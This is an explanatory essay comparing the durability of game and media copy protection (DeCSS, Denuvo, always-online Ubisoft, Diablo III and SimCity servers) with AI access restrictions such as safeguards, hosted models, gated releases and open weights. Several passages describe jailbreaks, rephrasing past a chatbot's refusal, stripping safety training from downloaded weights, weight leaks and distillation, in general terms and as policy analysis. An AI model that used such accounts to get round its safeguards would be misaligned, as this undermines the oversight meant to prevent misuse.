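# What DRM and always-online games show about whether AI access restrictions last

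## What do copy protection and AI access rules have in common?

An access restriction is any rule, enforced by technology, contract or law, on who may use a product and for what. Publishers of games, music and films have restricted access to their products for decades, mainly to stop buyers from copying them. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now restrict access to their models by training them to refuse certain requests, banning customers who break the rules, and keeping some of the strongest models for approved organisations. Both industries sell goods that are expensive to make and cheap to copy, and both want customers to use these goods without gaining full control over them.

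In *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, the security engineer Alec Muffett compares protecting AI models to three earlier attempts at control, over Unix source code, cryptography, and the copying of music and films. Muffett considers all three failures and expects the same for AI. The comparison fits some AI models much better than others, depending mostly on what the company gives the customer.

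### Locks on games, music and films

Digital rights management (DRM) is technology that limits how a buyer can use or copy a digital product. According to *Digital Rights Management*, an overview from the engineering association IEEE, the publisher in most systems encrypts the work so that it can't be used without a key, and attaches a licence stating who may open it, on which devices and for how long. Software on the buyer's device checks the licence before unlocking the work. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 Microsoft paper by Biddle, England and colleagues, gives examples of licence terms, such as playing a work once, playing it on three specific machines, or using a program for one hour.

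A crack is an altered copy of a program, or an added tool, that lets a product run without its protection. One famous crack, DeCSS, was a small program that removed the encryption from DVDs. US law in principle made it a crime to develop such tools, but Biddle and colleagues recount that the code spread across websites and newsgroups and was even printed on T-shirts. They call the underlying weakness "break once, break everywhere", meaning that what one person learns by defeating the protection on a single copy lets everyone else defeat it on theirs. If a protection didn't have that weakness, each new attacker would have to start from scratch.

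Some publishers also make always-online games, which must connect to their servers to run, even when somebody plays alone. Blizzard's *Diablo III* is the usual example.

### Locks on AI models

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model and change it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Like a film, a model is expensive to make but costs almost nothing to copy.

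Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4. A hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude, runs on its provider's servers, so users send requests and get answers but never hold the weights. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) compares this arrangement to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

Safeguards are a model's trained refusals and the filters and account checks around it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters for risky subjects. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that certain requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry go automatically to a weaker model, which lacks the reasoning ability to fulfil them.

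A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. On phones, "jailbreaking" means removing the maker's limits on which software the phone will run, which is closer to a crack. One study in the record of the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes a chatbot that refused a question about malicious software, then answered it when the user rephrased it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight policy, notes that even heavily protected hosted models can still be jailbroken.

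Finally, a company can use a gated release, which offers a model only to approved organisations or verified users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a release that combines gating with safeguards by offering the same underlying model as two products. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations that want Mythos 5.2 for security or biomedical work have to apply. Access was narrower in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview went to about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026).

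### Where a restriction can sit

How well any of this holds up depends a good deal on whose computer does the enforcing. There are three possibilities.

The restriction may sit entirely on the user's device, as with DVDs, offline games protected by software such as Denuvo, and open-weight models trained to refuse some requests. The user then has both the product and its protection, and can study them unobserved for as long as they like. Shevlane points out that a developer who hands out local copies of an AI system cannot directly monitor its use, and that users can retrain the model or remove its safety features. Researchers have proposed defences, such as encrypting the weights so that the model performs well only with a secret key, but Shevlane still calls local control "an uphill struggle".

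A product may instead run on the user's device but need a server's permission. In the process IEEE describes, a licence server identifies the device, checks that the customer has paid, and issues a signed licence that the software must verify before it plays anything. Streaming services issue passes that expire quickly, so they can cut off a customer or a compromised device. Always-online games also use this arrangement. The owner gains some continuing control, but paying customers lose the product whenever the connection or the server fails. How much security the owner gains depends on how much of the product the server supplies, because a server that only approves or refuses requests leaves the whole product on the user's device. Shevlane considers expiring licence keys for AI models and judges them likely to be less secure than keeping the model in the cloud.

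In the third arrangement, everything stays on the provider's server. Hosted AI models work this way, as do cloud gaming services that send the player only a video stream. The provider can vet customers, cap the number of requests, watch for misuse, close accounts, change the rules from one day to the next, and withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous. There is nothing on the user's machine to crack, so anyone trying to get around the restrictions has to jailbreak the model, use someone else's account, steal the weights, or train an imitation on the model's answers, which is called distillation.

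This matters for Muffett's argument because the best-known case for the futility of DRM, made by Biddle and colleagues, assumes that some fraction of users will get any "widely distributed object" in a form they can copy. They expressly excluded military, industrial and personal secrets, because the owners of those do not distribute them widely. Open-weight models fit the assumption. The weights of a hosted model are much more like an industrial secret, so the history of copied films does not by itself show that they will leak. Jailbreaks are a harder case, because the weights stay on the company's servers but the jailbreak itself is text that people can share as easily as a song.

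### Counterparts

Most ways for a restriction to fail in one industry have a rough equivalent in the other.

| Games, music and films | AI | What the user ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Cracked game | Downloaded model stripped of its safeguards | The product without its maker's limits |
| Pirated copy | Leaked weights | A copy the owner never agreed to give |
| Shared account | Resold AI access | Service under another customer's name |
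| Publisher removes DRM | Company loosens its AI limits | Fewer limits, with the owner's consent |

Cracking a game is much like stripping the safety training from an AI model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews a series of experiments on safety training and concludes that it is shallow and easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights. One difference is that a game cracker usually wants to avoid paying, whereas the developer of an open-weight model has normally given it away, so people who strip one are after the behaviour the developer tried to rule out.

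Pirated copies and leaked weights are less alike, because a pirate can start with a copy from any shop, while weights that a company has never released must come from inside the company or from someone it trusted with them. Account sharing, however, has hardly changed. In 2002, Biddle and colleagues already listed swapping keys and passwords by email among the ways people avoided paying.

Copy protection and AI access rules differ in law more than the table suggests. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to circumvent technology that controls access to copyrighted works, which makes cracking a DVD unlawful. In 2024 the U.S. Copyright Office considered a request to exempt researchers who probe AI systems for bias and other faults. It refused because the researchers did not appear to need an exemption. The statute defines an access control as a measure that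 requires "the application of information, or a process or a treatment" before anyone gets in. A password check fits that definition, but the Office reasoned that AI safeguards do not, because an almost endless variety of ordinary prompts pass through them and a jailbreak prompt is processed like any other. Most district courts that have ruled on the question have also found that logging in with valid credentials is not circumvention, even when the user has no permission.

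IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quoted Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office, who stressed that the decision was not a judgment of the research itself. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that the Office consults on exemptions, agreed with the Office about accounts but not about jailbreaks, so the question is partly open. An AI company that catches a jailbreaker relies mainly on its terms of service and, in practice, on closing the account.

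### Four measures

To set the two records side by side, it helps to ask the same four things of every restriction.

For a game, the **time to the first break** is the number of days between release and a working crack, and it is usually easy to establish. It is less clear for an AI model, because a jailbreak may work only on some subjects or only some of the time. The protection window runs from a product's release to the day its restriction stops mattering, which may not be the day of the first break. A crack that appears after most buyers have paid does little damage. A restriction can also stop mattering without being broken, if people can get something equivalent elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year.

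Breaks differ in how many people they serve. A downloadable crack serves everyone who wants the game, including people who could never have made the crack themselves, while a shared password serves a household. In their discussion of pay television, Biddle and colleagues give the general rule that a broadcaster's exposure to piracy grows with the number of customers who share a key.

DRM designers expect their systems to be broken and build in ways to repair them by updating the software on customers' devices. These updates don't affect unprotected copies already in circulation. Released model weights pose the same problem, because nobody can recall them and their developer can't make users install a fix. The provider of a hosted model can change it for every user at once.

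Owners can drop a restriction that nobody has broken if they decide it isn't worth annoying customers who have done nothing wrong. Biddle and colleagues argued that a song with DRM is a worse product than the free copy it competes with, and that sellers would probably earn more without DRM. AI safeguards can also inconvenience legitimate users. Anthropic acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that its filters would sometimes catch harmless requests, though on average they came into play in fewer than 5% of sessions.

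Erosion, the weakening of a restriction, can therefore come from circumvention, from substitutes, or from the owner's own decision to loosen it.

### Revenue and harm

The two industries differ most in the purpose of their restrictions. DRM protects revenue, while many AI restrictions are meant to prevent harm. Shevlane describes the aim as keeping dangerous capabilities from becoming widely accessible, and Anthropic justified the safeguards on Fable 5 by saying that people could otherwise misuse its cybersecurity skills "to cause serious damage".

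Copy protection can be broken and still succeed commercially. DeCSS broke DVD encryption and was available to anyone who looked for it. But enough people kept buying discs that Biddle and colleagues could still write that protected DVDs had "succeeded beyond the wildest expectations of the industry".

Suppose, for illustration, that a million people want a $60 game and 1% of them use a crack instead of paying. The publisher loses at most $600,000 out of $60 million, and probably less, because some of those people would never have bought the game. Now suppose a million people use an AI model and 1% get past its biology safeguards. That percentage is almost no help in estimating the damage, which depends on whether any of those 10,000 people means to hurt someone and is able to.

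The two kinds of restriction also need to stop different people. A publisher can ignore determined pirates, who were unlikely to pay anyway, as long as its copy protection discourages casual copying. For an AI company worried about weapons or cyberattacks, the determined few are the main concern. Bengio and colleagues point out that removing a dangerous open-weight model from a website hinders casual wrongdoers, but motivated ones can still find a saved copy.

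How much a jailbreak matters depends on what Bengio and colleagues call marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Someone who tricks a chatbot into repeating information from a library book gains very little. The same trick could matter a great deal on a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software. The stakes of a single evasion therefore rise as models become more capable, whereas the stakes of copying a film do not rise in this way.

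AI companies also have commercial motives. Shevlane notes that OpenAI kept its GPT-3 models behind an interface in 2020 partly for commercial reasons and partly because it worried about mass-produced disinformation. Axios reports that the requests Fable 5 diverts to a weaker model include some about distillation, which a competitor could use to build a cheaper imitation. That filter does much the same job as DRM. If a few people got past it, Anthropic would lose some business, but the biology filter on the same model has to meet a far stricter standard.

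## Why is protected software on a buyer's computer almost always cracked?

A publisher that sells a PC game gives every customer both the program and its copy protection, and only one customer has to break that protection. Biddle and colleagues, four engineers at Microsoft, argued from this in 2002 that any popular work would escape its copy protection. Denuvo, the best-known protection for PC games, is a good test of that argument. Crackers eventually broke it, but some games went uncracked for years, which the argument alone gives no reason to expect.

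### One copy is enough

The word "darknet" now usually refers to hidden websites. Biddle and colleagues used it for all the networks and habits through which people share digital goods, from file-sharing programs and copied CDs to passwords sent by email. Their case rests on three assumptions:

1. Some fraction of users will get any widely distributed work in a form they can copy.
2. Users will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
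3. Fast connections link users to one another.

The first assumption matters most, and it can hold even when the protection is good. An expert may break the protection, or a copy may leak before the publisher has applied any. Either way, one unprotected copy now exists. Under the other two assumptions, somebody downloads that copy and others can then download it from them, with each copy as good as the original. The protection on all the other copies then hardly matters, because nobody who wants the work for free needs to break it.

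Many protections have a further weakness called "break once, break everywhere", which means that a method that opens one copy opens them all. Making every lock different reduces the number of people who can break their own copy. It doesn't stop a song or film from spreading, because one person who opens a single copy can share the opened file without sharing the method.

The scrambling system on DVDs failed in both ways. Anyone with the program DeCSS could unscramble their own discs, and people without it could get the unscrambled films over the network. Few people had much reason to break the system until better compression, larger disks and faster connections made it practical to share films, and according to Biddle and colleagues, it fell very soon after that.

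Other protections of the period had lasted for months or years, but the engineers were not very reassured, because those systems mostly guarded works of little interest that people could also get elsewhere without protection. A protection may last because it is strong or because hardly anyone has tried to break it, and outsiders can't tell which. The same applies to any new restriction on AI that has no known failures yet.

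The damage from one break also depends on how easily people can share files. Biddle and colleagues described two extremes. If every interested person could get any file instantly, even sophisticated DRM would be useless. If people shared only within small, isolated groups of friends, even weak protection would work very well, because a break in one student dormitory would never spread to the next. In 2002, music was near the first extreme. Films were not, and only a very determined person would download one instead of renting it for a few dollars.

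The engineers thought programs were somewhat easier to protect than films. A device that plays a protected film has to hold a secret key and hide it from the device's owner, while software tied to one computer only has to resist being altered. Yet they observed that people had broken every software copy protection deployed up to then.

### How the odds grow with the number of copies

A little arithmetic makes the role of mass distribution clearer. Suppose that *n* people hold a copy, and that each has the same small chance *p* of breaking the protection and sharing the result. Any one of them fails to do so with probability 1 − *p*. If they act independently, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one break is

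1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* set first at one in a million and then at one in ten million, the results are as follows.

| People holding a copy | *p* = 1 in a million | *p* = 1 in ten million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 63.2% | 9.5% |
| 5,000,000 | 99.3% | 39.3% |

Both values of *p* are invented, and nobody knows the true value for any product, but they show how the risk of a crack grows with the number of buyers. A game with five million buyers is almost certain to be cracked, even though any given buyer is very unlikely to be the one who does it. With only 1,000 buyers, the same protection would probably survive. Stronger protection helps, as the right-hand column shows, but a publisher that sells ten times as many copies needs protection about ten times as hard to break to keep the risk the same.

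Since *p* covers both breaking and sharing, a publisher can also try to discourage sharing, for example by hiding a mark in each copy that identifies its buyer. Biddle and colleagues expected people to feel uneasy about passing on a file that might identify them, but doubted that such marks would be easy to use as evidence in court.

The 0.1% for 1,000 holders is the most misleading number in the table if read as an estimate for secret AI weights, because the employees and partners with access to them are not a random sample of shoppers. A thief will choose those with the best access and can bribe them, threaten them or break into their computers. If one of the thousand has a 10% chance of giving way, the chance of a leak is at least 10%, however loyal the other 999 are.

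Biddle and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding military, industrial and personal secrets from their argument. It covers works distributed to thousands or millions of practically anonymous users, so it doesn't apply to weights that stay inside a company. Those weights may be guarded well or badly, but the company doesn't expose them by selling copies to millions of strangers.

### Denuvo, 2014 to 2026

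Denuvo, an Austrian company owned by the security firm Irdeto, mainly sells software that publishers build into PC games to stop people from altering them. Big games sell millions of copies and attract skilled, persistent crackers, so all three of the 2002 assumptions hold. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* gives a rough chronology.

| Period | How Denuvo fared |
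|---|---|
| 2014 | Crackers need about a month to defeat the first version |
| Until 2017 | An upgraded version holds for about a year and a half |
| 2017 | Cracks on the day of release become normal again |
| 2018–2019 | A new layer of protection costs crackers weeks or months per game, until a full break in 2019 |
| 2020–2025 | The vast majority of protected games stay uncracked |
| December 2025 to April 2026 | A general bypass appears, and the list of unbroken games shrinks to nothing |

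Even the first month without a crack was almost unheard of at a time when, as Tom's Hardware reports, someone with moderate skills could get past an older disc check in an afternoon. Over the next year and a half, the leading crackers nearly gave up. At Denuvo's peak, games went uncracked for years, according to Outlook Respawn's *Is Denuvo's anti piracy era coming to an end*, although pirates still had plenty else to copy.

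Almost none of the buyers could have cracked the protection, and counting them all as possible crackers makes these long gaps hard to reconcile with the arithmetic above. The work took technical skill and a great deal of patience and free time, and it was usually unpaid. Tom's Hardware could name only two people who seemed to be working on Denuvo between 2020 and 2025, known as Empress and, later, voices38. A publisher could sell another million copies in those years without adding one capable attacker. The length of the gaps depended on how many people had the skill and how many hours they were willing to spend.

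The protection also had to be cracked again for each game. Once voices38 had cracked a game, everybody could play it, so "break once, break everywhere" fully applied within that game. But the crack was little use for the next game, which could take another few weeks or months of work. Two people were doing this work and new games came out steadily, so they never got to most of them.

Developers of open-weight models can't count on a shortage of skilled crackers. Only two people were cracking Denuvo, but safety training is so easy to reverse that a great many people can do it themselves. If researchers make that training much harder to remove, Denuvo's record suggests they could delay its removal significantly, perhaps by years for some models, but that the protection could then fail abruptly.

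In December 2025 a group called MKDev demonstrated a general bypass, which others soon adapted to one game after another, so games no longer waited in a queue to be cracked. Tom's Hardware reports that *Resident Evil Requiem*, one of the biggest releases of early 2026, lasted about an hour before it was cracked, and that pirates were sharing *Crimson Desert* on the day it came out. HotHardware's *DRM war escalates as hackers crack Denuvo* reported that the delay had shrunk from weeks to hours for some games. This hurt publishers, who were paying for that delay because expensive games earn most of their money around their release.

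The backlog of older games was broken almost as fast. Flores recalls in *There Are No More Remaining Uncracked Denuvo Games* that 52 titles were still unbroken about a month before the count reached zero. Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo has been bypassed in all single player games it previously protected* reports that the last unbroken single-player games were broken in late April 2026.

The FPS Review's *Denuvo Has Now Been Bypassed on Every Non-VR PC Game* attributes that zero to CrackWatch, an online community that tracks cracks and keeps its own list, so it is the pirates' own count. The thread quoted in GamingOnLinux's *Denuvo DRM reportedly fully cracked open* (2026) leaves out virtual-reality games and describes the position on a single day, 26 April. It also counts games where a cracker had removed Denuvo's checks from the program together with games where the checks were still there but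 had been bypassed.

The difference mattered to players because the early bypasses worked only for people willing to switch off important security features on their computers. Tom's Hardware called this an exceedingly poor idea, and some of the best-known distributors of pirated games refused to carry such releases until the bypass demanded less. So for a few months a game could be cracked but still unavailable to players who wouldn't weaken their computer's security. Classifying games only as "cracked" or "not cracked" misses this remaining protection, and the same may well be true of AI models that a hobbyist can unlock only with some sacrifice or risk.

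Denuvo promised stronger protection, and the publisher 2K Games reportedly turned to regular online checks. The older kind of crack, which required nothing of the player, was also becoming more common. InternetUA's *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026) reported that six well-known games were cracked within about a day in early September 2026. Most were far from new, and *Mortal Kombat 1* dated from 2023. But voices38 had needed only about a month to crack Capcom's recent *Pragmata*, and one of the six, *Far Cry 5*, was cracked by someone else, 0xZeOn, who had just returned. Denuvo had depended for five years on a shortage of skilled crackers. That shortage was easing while the bypass made their skills less necessary.

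Biddle and colleagues were therefore right that a popular program would get out, but their argument did little to predict when. Over the same twelve years, Denuvo's protection lasted anywhere from an hour to several years, depending on the version, the game and who was interested in cracking it. Tom's Hardware still judges that Denuvo stayed ahead of the crackers more often than not. That was a respectable result for a publisher that cares about the first few weeks of sales.

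### What the law adds

Biddle and colleagues considered legal action the most powerful challenge to file sharing, ahead of any technical lock. A sharing network needs a supply of new works, connections to carry them, devices to play them on, storage, and a way to search. Copy protection is meant to cut off the supply. Lawyers had more success attacking search. They forced early music websites offline and crippled Napster, whose users kept songs on their own computers but depended on the company's central index to find them.

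Gnutella, a later network, had no company behind it and no central index to shut down, but lawyers could trace its users' addresses. Every weakness the engineers found in such networks came from this lack of anonymity, and the problem was worse because a small minority of users supplied most of the files. Identifying those few users would badly damage the network. The engineers suspected that people would respond by sharing files among friends, which would be hard to monitor.

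In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) targets the people who break the protection. Van der Sar's *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* explains that the law's ban on circumvention also covers giving others tools or instructions for it, and that anyone harmed by a violation can sue. Denuvo needs that provision because it owns none of the games it protects and therefore can't sue for ordinary copyright infringement as a game publisher could.

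On 14 September 2026, Denuvo sued voices38 in a federal court in California. The company accused the cracker of bypassing its protection on 26 games, from *FIFA 20* to *Hogwarts Legacy*, and argued that cracks directly damage its business of selling protection. As far as Van der Sar knows, it had never before sued a cracker in a US court. It asked for damages and, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026), for an order covering "any past, present, or future video game". The coverage of future games mattered because voices38 had already released cracks for several more games by the time Denuvo filed its complaint. The cracker replied on Reddit that "Everything will continue as normal."

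The group DenuvOwO, which had used the bypass on more than 60 games, took the suit more seriously and shut down before the end of September. Sobiraj (2026), in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*, traces the news to a message from one of its members and to accounts that follow the piracy scene, which gave the lawsuit as the reason. No technical measure had stopped the group, one of the year's most productive suppliers, but a single lawsuit that neither targeted nor named it apparently frightened it into quitting.

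The group's work remained, though. A forum user quoted by Sobiraj suspected that its published releases contained everything another team would need to take over. If that is right, "break once, break everywhere" also limits what legal threats can do, because silencing the people who made a tool does not take it away from those who already have it.

The case against voices38 stalled because Denuvo didn't know who voices38 was. It knew of a Discord account, a Reddit account and seven profiles on Steam, Valve's online game shop. Denuvo first asked the three companies for the user's data. Valve and Reddit replied that their privacy policies prevented them from handing it over without a legal order, and Discord did not answer, according to Van der Sar in *Denuvo Asks Court to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Reveals Crypto Transactions*. Denuvo then asked the court for permission to issue subpoenas,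 which are binding demands for evidence.

*Denuvo gegen Voices38* (Frank, 2026) reports that Denuvo had drawn up 46 separate requests for data, which the judge, Haywood S. Gilliam Jr., thought was too much. On 8 October he told the company to justify each request or accept a much narrower model from another case, citing the possible intrusion into people's privacy. Denuvo chose the narrower model, and on 16 October the judge approved nine requests, one for each account. They covered names, contact details, internet addresses and any identity documents on file, but not payment data, login records or Reddit posts. Meanwhile, voices38 announced cracks for two games based on the *Demon Slayer* series.

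Denuvo learned very little from the responses to its subpoenas. Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* that Discord sent a one-page record of a deleted user, with no email address, phone number or internet address. Reddit handed over nothing and raised eleven objections, some based on the constitutional right to free speech. Valve produced records for all seven profiles, but these listed seven email addresses and several billing names, and pointed to at least five countries. Somebody had deleted one of the profiles on the day the judge approved the subpoenas.

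In November Denuvo had still not been able to deliver the complaint to anyone, and it asked for another 90 days to find the defendant. It wanted to follow up the email addresses and internet providers, and was looking at a private file-sharing site and cryptocurrency payments. Most of this would require further permission from the court or legal help from abroad. New cracks kept appearing, for *Atomfall* in October and *Phantom Blade Zero* in November. The *Phantom Blade Zero* crack was announced from a new Reddit account whose name differed from the old one by one character.

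Biddle and colleagues had seen legal action succeed against people who could be identified, and the two outcomes in 2026 fit that pattern fairly well. DenuvOwO's members evidently thought someone might find them, whereas voices38 seems to have prepared for exactly this kind of search. Biddle and colleagues also expected goods sold to corporations to suffer less from copying, because companies mostly try to stay legal and police their own networks. A ban on using leaked or stripped AI models would presumably have the same uneven effect, since a bank would comply and an anonymous hobbyist might not.

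A lawsuit also achieves less when more people are capable of cracking the software. When only one or two people were breaking Denuvo, unmasking either of them could have protected most new games for a long time. Denuvo went to court after the bypass was public and a second skilled cracker had resumed work, so even a complete victory over voices38 would have left other ways to get around the protection.

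Winning would still help Denuvo. Van der Sar points out that if voices38 never appears in court, Denuvo could win by default and obtain its order anyway, which would make it easier to get accounts and download links removed. A win would also confirm that a DRM maker can sue someone who cracks its protection, which might discourage new crackers. Pirated games would then be a little harder to find, but the existing copies would remain because the court can't delete them from private computers.

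## Do games that need a server resist cracking better?

Some publishers make a game depend on a server that only they control. Ubisoft released *Assassin's Creed II* on PC in March 2010 and required players to stay connected to its servers, but crackers removed the requirement in about seven weeks. Blizzard released *Diablo III* in May 2012 with what looked to players like the same always-online rule, and ten years passed before outsiders published a way to play the whole story without Blizzard's servers. The difference was that Ubisoft's servers mostly gave permission to play, while Blizzard's ran part of the game.

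### Permission or part of the game

With many always-online games, the buyer receives the complete game, and the server only authorizes play. The code that checks for this authorization is also on the player's computer, so a cracker can remove it like any other copy protection.

Other publishers run part of the game on their own servers. A server might determine what treasure a defeated monster drops, or keep the only record of what each character owns, and send the player just the results. Someone who cuts that connection has an incomplete program, and to complete it they have to write a substitute server, working out what the original did without seeing its code.

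The two designs differ in what would happen if the server approved every request and did nothing else. If the game would still work normally, it needs the server only for permission. If monsters would stand still and treasure chests would stay empty, the server runs part of the game. A substitute server is much harder to make than an ordinary crack, but "break once, break everywhere" still applies, because once someone makes one, others can use it.

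### Ubisoft's constant connection

Ubisoft first applied its rule to *Assassin's Creed II*, *Silent Hunter 5* and *The Settlers 7*, which paused if the connection dropped, even for somebody playing alone. The first serious outage came within days of the European release. Martin (2010), in *Ubisoft's DRM servers go down, games unplayable*, reported on 8 March that the system had been broken for about ten hours and nobody could play. According to the trade site Game Developer, Ubisoft first blamed heavy demand and then an attack on its servers. It said that 95% of players were unaffected and that the trouble hit people trying to start a game. Whichever account is more accurate, an attack like this can hurt only paying customers, since a fully cracked copy no longer contacts the server.

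Reports of a crack were already circulating, and Ubisoft replied that the hacked versions were incomplete. Early ones were, because the game fetched some of its files from the server, and certain missions wouldn't load in those copies. Holding back files delays crackers only until somebody has collected them all. SpectralShock reported in *Ubisoft's PC DRM hacked on Assassin's Creed 2* that a group called Skid Row released an altered program in April that needed no connection at all.

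Seven weeks was still a decent result, given that Denuvo's first version, four years later, lasted about a month. If Ubisoft only wanted to protect the first weeks of sales, its rule may have worked, but it never published evidence of that. In 2011 the company claimed "a clear reduction in piracy" from the constant connection. When Rock Paper Shotgun asked for the data in an interview, *Ubisoft On DRM, Piracy And PC Games* (2012), Stephanie Perotti, Ubisoft's director for online games, called the claim "an unfortunate comment" and declined to give figures, which the company considered confidential.

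By then Ubisoft was giving up the constant connection requirement. In January 2011 it dropped the requirement for a few games, including *Assassin's Creed II*, though these still had to reach a server when started. GameSpot's *Ubisoft relaxes DRM on select titles* noted that *The Settlers 7* kept the full requirement. Perotti said in September 2012 that since June 2011 all of the company's PC games had needed only a single activation after installation, but Engadget's *Ubisoft doing away with 'always-on' DRM* (2012) pointed out that *From Dust* and *Driver: San Francisco* had both come out after June 2011 with the constant connection, which Ubisoft removed after complaints.

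Paying customers had also lost access without an attack. A planned move to new servers stopped people from playing *HAWX 2*, *The Settlers 7* and *Might & Magic: Heroes VI*, according to a TechPowerUp news item. Ubisoft had meant to keep some games playable during the move but failed. Perotti wouldn't call the policy a mistake, but Slashdot's *Ubisoft Ditches Always-Online DRM Requirement From PC Games* (2012) quotes Chris Early, another Ubisoft executive, as saying that the checks were "more inconvenient to our paying customers".

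### *Diablo III* and the missing half

Blizzard's launch went worse than Ubisoft's. About 6.3 million people played *Diablo III* in its first week, according to PC Gamer's *Diablo 3*, and on the first day many saw only "Error 37", the message for a busy server. The US servers went down for three hours of emergency maintenance, and PCR's *Diablo III launch day server woes* (2012) reported that some buyers waited more than half a day to play. In South Korea, where the law entitles people to a refund for a product that doesn't work, the Fair Trade Commission raided Blizzard's office. PC Gamer's *Blizzard to issue refunds to South Korean gamers* (2012) reports that Blizzard then offered refunds to players at level 40 or below. The government also fined Blizzard 8 million won, about $7,000, for rejecting earlier complaints.

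Players asked why they needed a server to play *Diablo III* alone. Mike Morhaime, Blizzard's president, answered that the company had designed it as an online game from the beginning, and added that Blizzard had not yet seen a working crack. The game's director gave a more technical reason in PC Gamer's *Diablo 3 game director on lack of offline mode*. To allow offline play, Blizzard would have to "put our server architecture onto the client", meaning the player's machine. Blizzard had done that with *Diablo II*, and the director blamed it for widespread cheating and duplicated items. Duplication was a bigger danger in *Diablo III* because players could sell items for real money in Blizzard's auction house.

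Blizzard later showed that the adventure in Diablo 3 doesn't need a server. It had planned to make the console version online-only too, but found that many console owners never connected their machines, according to Shacknews' *Online-only Diablo 3 for consoles considered, but dropped*. Blizzard left out the auction house and let people play offline. When Kotaku Australia compared the two versions over a weak connection, arrows fired noticeably late on PC but immediately on a PlayStation 4, even with the console offline.

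So Blizzard could have put the whole game on PCs and chose not to. Whatever its reason, that choice protected the PC version, because crackers can't copy code they have never received. A publisher's claim to "need" a server is therefore weak evidence of how well the game will resist cracking.

In August 2022 a Russian group released a substitute server that, according to Fossbytes' *Diablo 3 Server Emulation Crack Released After 10 Years*, let people play all five acts of the story offline. By the project's own description, its makers had to recreate much of the game, including accounts, quests, dungeon layouts, item generation rules and enemy behaviour.

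The need for a server probably doesn't explain all of the ten years it took to crack *Diablo III*. More than 12 million people had bought the PC and Mac version, so many of those most interested already owned it, and writing a server is a big unpaid job with little reward if demand is low. Blizzard's *Diablo II: Resurrected*, released in September 2021, offers a rough comparison. It can be played offline but has to check in every 30 days, as Techdirt's *'Diablo 2 Resurrection' Includes 30 Day Online Check In* (2022) reported. According to Fossbytes, the group that wrote the *Diablo III* server had also cracked *Resurrected* by the time it released that server, when *Resurrected* was about a year old. Both games had the same publisher and were cracked by the same group, but the one that needed only a periodic check-in was cracked far sooner after its release.

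Players had been rebuilding another Blizzard game, *World of Warcraft*, for much longer. Released in 2004, it is a subscription game in which thousands of people share a world that runs on Blizzard's servers. Enthusiasts have written their own servers for it. Some recreate an old version as exactly as they can, and one project, Kronos, released new areas in stages, as Blizzard had. Others keep developing an old version. Turtle WoW, for example, added its own continuing story.

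These servers let people into a copy of the world without Blizzard's permission, but not into Blizzard's own world. A player's existing character stays on the official server, as do friends who still subscribe. Other players are a large part of what a subscriber pays for in a game like this, and a rebuilt server has to attract its own. The unofficial servers could also offer the game as people remembered it, which made them a better product than Blizzard's current game for players who wanted that version.

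### What *SimCity*'s servers did

Electronic Arts (EA) released *SimCity*, made by its studio Maxis, on 5 March 2013. The game needed a constant internet connection, and four days later some buyers still couldn't play. Amazon stopped selling the download version because of the server problems, and EA gave buyers a free game as compensation.

Maxis offered a defence that Ubisoft lacked, saying that SimCity's servers did real work. Before the launch, studio head Lucy Bradshaw explained that they handled trade between cities and the spread of crime and pollution across a region, and updated each city every three minutes, according to PC Gamer's *Maxis explains the use of SimCity always-online DRM*. After the launch, she said that Maxis had moved "a significant amount of the calculations" to the servers, and that an offline version would take a lot of engineering.

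Players soon had reason to doubt this. The gaming site Kotaku disconnected the game from the internet and found that it ran for about 20 minutes before it stopped. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *Maxis Insider Tells RPS*, a developer who had worked on *SimCity* then said that the servers did none of the computation for the player's own city. They passed messages between cities, stored saved games and looked for cheating. A reply could take several minutes, which is too slow for the servers to have been running a city from moment to moment.

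*SimCity Modded For Offline Play* (Kato, 2013) reported on 14 March, nine days after the game's release, that a modder (a player who alters games) had removed the time limit on offline play. The player still had to load the city from EA's server first and reconnect to save it. A day later, in a post quoted in *Maxis "Rejected" Offline Mode For SimCity* (Biessener, 2013), Bradshaw conceded, "So, could we have built a subset offline mode? Yes." Maxis had rejected the idea because it didn't fit its vision of connected cities.

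A year later Maxis built the offline mode after all and released it as a free update on 18 March 2014. The studio said the work took more than six and a half months. According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Maxis*, programmers had to translate the regional system into another programming language, make the player's machine produce the data that the servers used to send, and rework how the game saved and loaded cities.

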